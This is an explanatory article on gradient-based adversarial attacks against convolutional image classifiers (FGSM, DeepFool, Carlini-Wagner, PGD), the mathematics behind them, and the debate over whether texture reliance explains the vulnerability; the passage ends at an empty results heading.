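# Gradient-based attacks on convolutional image classifiers, defences against them, and the role of texture

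## Convolutional classifiers, adversarial perturbations and what texture means

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "truck". From about 2012 to 2020 the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over a picture and combine the responses layer by layer. The field shifted to another design, the transformer, in 2021, according to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), though CNNs remain in use.

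A CNN can label nearly every ordinary test photograph correctly and still mislabel an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Researchers call the copy an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. One popular explanation is that CNNs rely mainly on texture, such as a cat's fur, and that attacks succeed by altering it. Judging this explanation requires understanding how CNNs compute an answer and being careful about what "texture" means.

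### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Computers usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and programmers rescale them to between 0 and 1. Much of the research uses two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and its images are 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers each. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes and more than a million photographs, which researchers commonly crop or resize to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

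A filter is a small block of weights. In Li and colleagues' worked example, it covers 5 by 5 pixels in all three colours. At each position the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. A high total means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern. Sliding the filter over a 32 by 32 image gives a 28 by 28 grid of responses, called an activation map, and six filters give six maps. The network sets negative responses to zero and runs the next layer's filters over the maps. Pooling layers shrink the maps, often by keeping only the largest response in each small block, which makes a feature's exact position matter less. Training sets the filters' weights. Filters in the first layer then tend to respond to oriented edges and contrasting colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

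The region of the image that can influence a given unit is the unit's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width for a simple chain of layers:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions a filter moves at each step. Three layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 give a field 7 pixels wide; a stride of 2 in the first layer raises this to 11. In a deep network, a unit's field can in theory cover the whole picture. In practice, pixels near the centre of the field have the most influence, so a unit whose field covers a whole cat may depend mostly on one patch of it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found, in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, that influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of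 the theoretical area.

The last layers turn the maps into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck become about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training is meant to reduce a measure of error called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a truck.

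### Two gradients from one loss

The course notes for Stanford's *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. The loss J(θ, x, y) therefore has a gradient with respect to any of its inputs. Here θ is the weights, x is the image and y is the correct label.

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. Backpropagation computes this gradient by applying the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats this for many batches of images.

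An attacker holds the weights fixed and extends the same backward calculation to the pixels. The result, called the input gradient, has the same shape as the image. For a CIFAR-10 image it contains 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one colour value of one pixel increases. Changing the pixels in the direction that increases the loss makes the correct class less probable, and the fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. The calculation does not involve any measure of texture or shape, so experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting pattern amounts to a change of texture.

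### Budgets, access and accuracy

Let δ be the perturbation, so that the classifier receives x + δ. In *A decade of adversarial examples*, Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025) distinguish untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network returns any incorrect class, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it returns a class the attacker chose beforehand. The difference is large on ImageNet, where dozens of classes are dog breeds. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network mistakes one breed of terrier for another, but getting it to classify a terrier as an ostrich takes a targeted attack.

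A perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of δ under a chosen norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0 or rise to 11, because the result must still be a valid pixel. The attacker may change all 3,072 values by the full amount, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74. On a 224 by 224 image, the same budget allows a length of about 12.2. An attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it out. With an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an attacker can shift one colour value by half its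 range or every value by about 2.3 steps.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for limiting the change to each pixel separately. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to one. That reasoning does not justify a limit of 8/255, which relies on the looser judgement that people can still easily recognise the picture.

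Attackers also differ in what they can get at. In a white-box attack they know everything about the target, which *A Study for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020) lists as its architecture, weights and gradients. In a transfer attack they compute the perturbation on a network of their own and try it on the target. In a black-box attack they submit images to the target and see only its outputs. (Many writers file transfer under black-box, since neither needs the target's weights.)

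Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Suppose a network correctly labels 9,500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 changes 9,000 of those labels to wrong ones. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 5%. A weaker attack would have given a higher robust accuracy, so any measured value is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack within the same budget.

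### The discovery of 2013

Security researchers had already fooled spam filters and other simple classifiers when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Most people assumed that a tiny change to a training image would not change the label a good network gave it, since the change does not alter what the image depicts. To test this, they picked a wrong label and searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would make the network return it, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

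The search found a close adversarial example for every network and every image tested. AlexNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", and the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about one sixteenth that size, computed for the particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of a perturbation evidently mattered far more than its size.

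Some of the perturbations also worked on other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations made for one network produced an error rate of 5.9% on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The weakness was therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, these MNIST networks were not convolutional, and simple linear classifiers of the same digits also had adversarial examples.

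### Three things called texture

In technical use, texture usually means a repeated surface pattern. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which roughly means that the statistics are the same in every part of the region. By this definition, many bottles side by side are a texture, although a single bottle is an object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture more practically as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of various sizes, as honeycomb does.

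Researchers often compute texture in this sense from a CNN's own activation maps. For each pair of filters i and j in a layer, they multiply the two responses at every position m and add up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₘ Fᵢₘ Fⱼₘ

The resulting table, a Gram matrix, records which features occur together but not where. It only partly captures what people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) took 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "woven", and used an algorithm to group them by the Gram matrices of twelve CNNs. The best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, out of a possible 5.5. This mismatch also affects experiments that use textures generated from Gram matrices.

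Other writers use "texture" to mean high spatial frequency, or brightness or colour that changes within a few pixels. Girija (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, describes texture bias as a preference for "local, high-frequency patterns". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, include repetition, high-frequency variation and fine surface detail in one definition. But sharp outlines are also high-frequency. Burgert and colleagues tested their filters on 800 ImageNet pictures. A Gaussian blur left 31% of the high-frequency energy and scored 66% for preserved shape, while a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges, left 49% and scored 80%. Neither filter removed surface detail without losing some shape.

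The loosest usage counts any small local feature as texture. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built BagNets, networks that score small patches of an image separately, average the scores and apply softmax, ignoring how the patches fit together. The patches that counted most for flamingos were beaks. For the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, they were fingers against a greenish background. Geirhos and colleagues cite the good accuracy of BagNets as a sign that local textures might suffice for ImageNet. But a beak is not a texture by their own definition, because it is a local shape, the form of a part.

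A photograph of a tabby cat shows how far the meanings diverge.

| Part of the picture | Repeated surface pattern? | High spatial frequency? | Small local feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine hairs in the fur | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad tabby stripes | Yes | Mostly no | Partly: a stripe or two fits in a patch |
| An ear | No | At its edges | Yes |
| Outline of the whole cat | No | Yes, where it is sharp | No, only fragments of it |

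Blurring a photograph of a striped cat removes the individual hairs and softens the ears and outline, but leaves the stripes visible. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them destroys the outline but preserves the fur, along with any ear that falls inside a single square. A network that still recognises the shuffled cat may therefore be using fur or ears, and the experiment alone does not show which. The safest usage is to reserve "texture" for repeated surface patterns, "high frequency" for fine detail such as hairs, and "local features" for anything that fits within a small area, such as an ear.

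### The texture argument

The explanation of adversarial examples by texture comes down to two premises and a third drawn from them:

1. CNNs decide mainly from texture.
2. Gradient-based perturbations work by changing texture.
3. Reducing a CNN's reliance on texture would therefore make it robust.

Geirhos and colleagues proposed the "texture hypothesis", that CNNs classify objects more by texture than by global shape. Their main evidence was an experiment using images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Burgert and colleagues reply that CNNs rely predominantly on local shape. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, because a network that recognised cats by their ears would neglect global shape, as Geirhos and colleagues hold, without using texture.

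There is less evidence that adversarial perturbations work by changing texture. *Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) suggests that attacks "might come from textural-level perturbations", and cites an altered panda image that a network classified as a monkey because a patch of the panda's skin, viewed alone, resembled a monkey's face. A face is an arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth, so the example fits local shape better than texture. Small perturbations also defeated linear classifiers on MNIST, even though handwritten strokes have almost no surface pattern and linear classifiers have no layers of filters to detect one. Adversarial examples therefore do not depend on texture in general, though texture could still be the main way they fool CNNs trained on photographs.

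*PatchAttack* (2020) infers that the best defence against its own attack is a model that relies primarily on shape. This is reasonable for an attack that pastes patches of foreign texture onto an image. Extending it to faint perturbations of every pixel also requires assuming that shape cues such as ears and outlines are harder to disturb within the perturbation budget than textures such as fur. A network that relied on ears would still compute its evidence for an ear from pixel values through a differentiable function, so an attacker could follow its input gradient just as well.

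## Mathematical analysis: why a small step along the gradient changes the answer

An attacker who knows the input gradient must still choose how much to increase or decrease each pixel without exceeding the budget ε. The best choice is hard to compute for a deep network, but easy if one assumes that the loss changes linearly near the image. The simplest gradient attack uses this assumption.

### The fast gradient sign method

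Write g for the input gradient of the loss J at the image x. For a small perturbation δ,

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where i runs over the colour values of the image. Only the sum depends on δ, so the attacker needs to make it as large as possible. An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε independently of the rest, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The best δᵢ is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where gᵢ is negative:

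δ = ε · sign(g)

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one backward pass through the network and raises the approximate loss by ε Σ |gᵢ|.

An L2 budget limits the total length of δ, so a larger change to one value leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum cannot exceed the length of g times the length of δ, and it reaches that limit when the two point the same way:

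δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

The gain is now ε‖g‖₂. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the name "Fast Gradient L2" for this version. Suppose an image had only two values, with gradients of 0.3 and −0.4. FGSM would change them by ε and −ε, for a gain of 0.7ε. The L2 step would change them by 0.6ε and −0.8ε, for a gain of 0.5ε. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient, while the L2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient.

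Both formulas are exact for a linear function and approximate for any other. The approximation was good enough for an effective attack on a CNN. Goodfellow and colleagues' FGSM, with a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, gave the network an error rate of 87%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong labels.

### Small changes that add up

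The effect is easy to calculate for a linear classifier. It multiplies each of the d values in an image by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and returns one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. The gradient of the score is the list of weights w. An FGSM step therefore shifts the score by ε Σ |wᵢ|, which equals ε times the average absolute weight times d.

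Take an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255. Each value can then shift the score by about 0.0003.

| | CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from the aligned step | 0.96 | 47 |
| Standard deviation of the shift from random signs | 0.017 | 0.12 |
| Ratio | 55 | 388 |

In the aligned step every contribution has the same sign, so the total grows in proportion to d. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel, and because the variances add, the standard deviation of the total grows only as √d. The advantage of the aligned step therefore grows as √d, which is 55 for the small image and 388 for the large one. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less harmful than computed perturbations.

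The table assumes that all weights have the same absolute size. If they follow a bell curve, the ratio for the CIFAR-10 image falls to about 44, and if a single weight dominates, it falls to about 1. Under an L2 budget, the ratio is √d regardless of the weights, because a random direction in d dimensions has a typical overlap of 1/√d with any fixed direction.

A shift of 0.96 in the score changes the answer only if it is larger than the score's absolute value. The size of the smallest L-infinity perturbation that moves an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary is the absolute score divided by Σ |wᵢ|. In the CIFAR-10 example, an image with a score of 0.5 is vulnerable, but one with a score of 5 is not.

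### Does a larger image make matters worse?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, because the shift in the model's output grows with the number of dimensions, d, even when the limit on each pixel's change stays fixed. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. Engineers favour components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative responses to zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

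*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the argument about dimension. Programmers start training with weights proportional to 1/√d, where d is the unit's number of inputs, to keep the unit's output at a stable size. The larger image in the table has 49 times as many values as the smaller one, so the typical weight on each value should be seven times smaller. The aligned step then moves the larger image's score by about 6.7 instead of 47, and random noise moves the score by 0.017 for both images. The shift from the aligned step still grows with dimension, but in proportion to √d rather than d.

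Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of architecture. Their evidence for trained networks is only experimental. In those experiments the growth persisted, but it weakened when they penalised large gradients more heavily.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, raised the more basic objection that the ordinary score may also grow with the size of the image. They trained one linear classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with L2 lengths of 4.6 and 31 respectively. Both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions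 made no visible difference.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of weights. The contributions of random weights to the ordinary score mostly cancel, so the score stays about the same size while the aligned step grows. Weights trained on the enlarged digits line up with the digits, so the score grows as fast as the step. Interpolation also adds pixels without adding information, so it is not quite equivalent to taking a sharper photograph.

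Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with 10,000 dimensions and no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half of the image was random noise; the right half was black in one class and white in the other. Their classifier learned to ignore the left half. To reach its decision boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey, changing each pixel there by 0.5, about sixteen times the usual budget of 8/255. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples, because the classes must also lie close to the boundary, relative to the size of the weights.

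### Testing the linear explanation on networks

Proofs about untrained networks extend part of the argument beyond linear classifiers. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one gradient step flips the sign of the output with high probability in two-layer networks with random weights and an output of about 1. The step is about 1/√d as long as the input, where d is the input dimension. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly a fiftieth, ignoring constants. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions and to deeper networks, showing that the size of a successful step relative to the input tends to zero as the dimensions grow.

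Networks with random weights have learned nothing about texture, so a texture bias cannot be necessary for this kind of vulnerability. But the proofs concern random weights, and training changes weights a great deal. The proofs also do not show that vulnerability is inevitable. Trusov and colleagues point out that human perception maps images to labels without being disrupted by these perturbations, and that a large enough network can in theory approximate such a mapping. They attribute the vulnerability to how people train networks.

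Transfer between networks is some of the best support for the linear explanation. If the direction of a perturbation matters more than its exact position, then any perturbation with a positive overlap with another network's gradient may fool that network as well. Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that different networks make the same mistakes because they all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. They tested this on MNIST with adversarial examples computed for a deep network. When a linear softmax classifier also got such an image wrong, it gave the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored pattern, did so 54.3% of the time. The linear classifier agreed more often, as predicted, but the RBF network's agreement was still well above what random choice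 among nine wrong digits would give. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly and found evidence against it. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and their algorithm finds every point where a straight path through image space crosses from one piece to the next. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM counterpart would lie on the same piece. Instead, the path between them crossed many pieces, typically more than a random step of the same length did. The gradients along the path also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

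Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer pieces along such paths, which is awkward for the claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A weaker version survives. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of a network's input gradients predicted its vulnerability closely, so a large gradient is a good warning sign even when it poorly describes the path from any one image. FGSM needs the loss to rise along its path, and a curved rise will do. (Iterative attacks recompute the gradient as they go, which helps precisely because it changes.)

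### Boundaries that pass close to the data

Large gradients and nearby boundaries describe the same weakness without explaining why training produces it. Geometric explanations start from the fact that real photographs fill a tiny part of image space, since most arrays of pixel values look like static. Researchers picture the photographs as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

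Tanay and Griffin explain this by boundary tilting. Suppose each picture consisted of two numbers, s and t, where s is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and t is 0 in every real picture. The scores s and s + 10t classify every real picture identically, so training on real pictures cannot distinguish them by accuracy. But with the score s + 10t, lowering t by slightly more than 0.1 changes a cat's classification to dog, whereas with the score s the picture would have to change by more than 1.

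The same holds approximately if t varies a little. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data varies a million times less along one direction than along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

They saw tilting in linear classifiers trained to tell 3s from 7s. With a strong penalty on large weights, the weight vector resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and successful perturbations were visible smudges. As they relaxed the penalty, the classifier began to overfit, and its weights shifted towards directions in which the data varied little. Perturbations became fainter and looked like random noise, as they do for CNNs trained on ImageNet. After a standard rescaling of the pixels, changing values near the edge of the image could change the answer without altering the digit, so the attack involved neither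 the object's texture nor its shape.

This improves on the linear explanation because it predicts which linear classifiers will be vulnerable to faint perturbations. However, Tanay and Griffin analyse only linear classifiers and offer the explanation as a hypothesis for deep networks. Overfitting is also an unlikely cause of perturbations that transfer between models because, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued, models that overfit in different ways should not agree so often on the same wrong class. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

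Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a related account for deep networks. In their model, training first pulls the boundary close to the whole image manifold, a phase they call clinging. It then forms shallow dimples that place each training image just on the correct side. A steep score perpendicular to the manifold lets shallow dimples separate neighbouring images of different classes, but it also lets a short perpendicular step cross the boundary. Such a step spreads over thousands of dimensions, so it looks like noise and does not resemble the target class.

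Shamir and colleagues could watch both phases directly only in two and three dimensions. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary of a deep CNN during training. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the answer by itself. The part along the manifold had hardly any effect on the network but made visual sense. In one example it began to open the loops of an 8, making it look more like a 2, and in another it turned the grass under an aeroplane blue, like the sea around a ship.

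In these experiments, the "perpendicular" part is whatever the autoencoder cannot reproduce. Autoencoders compress partly by discarding high spatial frequencies, so this part may include real fine detail such as fur, and the split does not separate texture from meaningless noise. Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence in any case, because the manifold in these experiments has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions than the image space. Even a random direction would typically be at 70 to 85 degrees to it, and Shamir and colleagues observe that random noise is mostly perpendicular. Attacks confined to the manifold need much larger changes, which is more informative, but a random gradient would also produce some of that difference. The model is formally defined for two classes and L2 distances, and Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem.

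*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) still uses this general picture. It analyses defences by the volume of misclassified points around an image, and describes adversarial training as reducing "dimples" in the boundary. Shamir and colleagues say that adversarial training deepens them. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because for Shamir and colleagues a dimple carries the boundary away from a training image, and in both accounts adversarial training leaves more room around the image.

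### What convolution adds

None of these accounts depends on convolution. A convolutional layer differs from a fully connected one in that its filters are small and it applies the same filter at every position (weight sharing). Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) argue in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* that this combination biases networks towards fine detail.

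The analysis starts from an earlier theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about networks without activation functions, which compute a linear function β of the image. Many β may fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent on a fully connected network favours one with a small L2 norm. If the layers are convolutional and each filter is as wide as the image, it favours a β built from few spatial frequencies. This bias is stronger in deeper networks. The theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or low.

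Ortega Caro and colleagues use the Fourier uncertainty principle to prove that shrinking the filters of a linear convolutional network concentrates more of β's energy in high frequencies. Under this principle, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. For example, a blurring filter that averages three neighbouring pixels still passes a third of the contrast of alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, while one that averages 32 pixels passes none.

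The proof supports a weaker claim than that wording suggests. The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the energy outside a chosen frequency band. A smaller filter raises that minimum, but the actual energy need not rise. Two layers of the three-pixel average pass only a ninth of the stripes' contrast, so stacked small filters can also suppress fine detail. Whether they do depends on what the filters learn, and the evidence on that is experimental.

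Ortega Caro and colleagues hid a faint pattern identifying the class in every CIFAR-10 training and test image, and varied its frequency. They trained linear networks with three hidden layers, which scored about 40% without the pattern. All of them could use a low-frequency pattern. With a high-frequency one, the network with small shared filters reached 98%, while the network with full-width filters stayed at 41%. A "locally connected" network, which has small filters but separate weights at each position, reached 55%, so weight sharing mattered as well as filter size.

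Adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern, with more high-frequency energy for networks with small shared filters than for the alternatives. The later journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extended the comparison to five datasets and to large ImageNet models, where convolutional networks again had higher-frequency perturbations than vision transformers. The exceptions were MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, which contain little useful high-frequency information. Convolution appears to make fine detail easier to learn when that detail helps classify the images.

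Convolution does not appear to create the vulnerability. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attacks of Ortega Caro and colleagues succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on every architecture, including fully connected networks and vision transformers. Because these rates are so close to the maximum, the comparison cannot show whether convolutional networks would fail at smaller budgets than the others. Sharp outlines are also high-frequency, so a bias towards high frequencies is not necessarily a bias towards texture.

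## Attack experiments on undefended networks

An attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer, or fix a budget ε and look for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most, as FGSM does. Researchers improved both kinds of attack between 2013 and 2020, and the test that then became standard combines them. The results that provide evidence about texture are which networks the attacks fooled and how small a change was enough.

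### Searching for the smallest perturbation

In the search that revealed adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues used the loss for a chosen wrong label t, because the label itself jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They minimised

c · ‖δ‖ + J(θ, x + δ, t)

The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. Raising c shrinks the perturbation but may make the attack fail, so they solved the problem repeatedly with different values of c to look for the smallest perturbation that worked. On a 2015 laptop, attacking one CIFAR-10 image this way took more than 50 seconds, compared with 0.18 seconds for FGSM.

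Those timings come from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, who replaced the search over c with geometry. For a linear classifier with two classes and score f(x) = w · x + b, the shortest route to the decision boundary runs straight along w:

δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

The length of this step is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. For a deep network, DeepFool approximates the score as linear around the current image and steps to the point where this linear approximation equals zero. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% so that the image lands past the boundary.

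With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and steps towards the nearest one. The estimate is the correct class's lead over the rival, divided by the length of that lead's gradient. Suppose the correct class, "cat", leads "dog" by 2 and "truck" by 3, and the gradients of these leads have lengths of 4 and 10. The boundary with "dog" is then about 0.5 away and the boundary with "truck" about 0.3, so DeepFool moves towards "truck" even though "dog" has the second-highest score.

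DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. On a CIFAR-10 CNN called Network in Network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, against 2.4% for L-BFGS, and each took about a second to compute. FGSM's perturbations averaged 12%, using the smallest budget that fooled the network on 90% of images. Measuring by L2 length puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it was designed for L-infinity budgets, but an L-infinity version of DeepFool still needed perturbations only a third as large as FGSM's. DeepFool is greedy, so it may miss the smallest perturbation, and as published it is untargeted.

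Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to targeted attacks and a weighted sum, but changed the term that measures success. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ , −κ )

Here Z is the list of class scores for the altered image before softmax. The inner difference, or margin, is how far the target class t trails the best other class, so a negative margin means the attack has succeeded. With κ = 0, the term stops falling once t draws level. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t leads by κ, which produces examples that the network misclassifies more confidently.

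Using the margin avoids a problem with objectives stated in probabilities. If the logit for "cat" exceeds the logit for "dog" by 20, softmax gives "dog" a probability of about two in a billion, and the gradient of that probability is similarly small. The image then barely changes unless c is very large. But the gradient grows quickly once the image starts to change, and with such a large c, the size of the perturbation has almost no effect on the optimisation. For one such objective, Carlini and Wagner found that the c needed at the start was about a million times larger than the c suitable near the boundary. The margin's gradient does not shrink in this way. On MNIST, perturbations found with the margin had an average L2 length of 3.47, against 4.35 for an objective based on the usual cross-entropy loss.

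In this formula c multiplies the margin, not the perturbation size, so the best c is the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner looked for it by binary search, trying 20 values and running up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they set each altered pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised w. They also rounded the results to whole brightness levels, which matters when the perturbation changes pixels by only a level or two.

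The L-infinity attack also needed a different penalty, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. Its gradient therefore affects one pixel at a time, and two pixels can alternate as the largest without either shrinking much. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it.

### Taking several steps within a fixed budget

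FGSM uses the gradient at the original image for the whole of its step, although Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the gradient changes greatly along the way. The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇J(θ, xₙ, y)) )

The attack starts at the original image. Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original and between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues set α to one brightness level and took ten steps for a budget of 8, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

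They also introduced a targeted version, the iterative least-likely class method. It picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, then changes the image in steps that lower the loss for that class.

The basic iterative method always starts from the same point and so follows a single path. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it many times and keep the best result. For CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. With these settings, a red value of 120 can move between 112 and 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 127:

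| Step | Value before | Sign of the gradient | Value after adding the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | Positive | 129 | 128 |
| 2 | 128 | Negative | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | 126 | Negative | 124 | 124 |

The first step overshoots the budget, so the projection brings the value back to 128. The other 3,071 values have also moved, which changes the sign of the gradient for this value, so lowering it now raises the loss. FGSM would have set the value to 112 or 128 and left it there. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead of treating each value separately. If the perturbation has a length of 0.6 and the budget is 0.5, the attack multiplies every change by five sixths.

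If the loss surface has many peaks, PGD's result could depend on its starting point. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points within the budget, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks.

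### Results on digits and photographs

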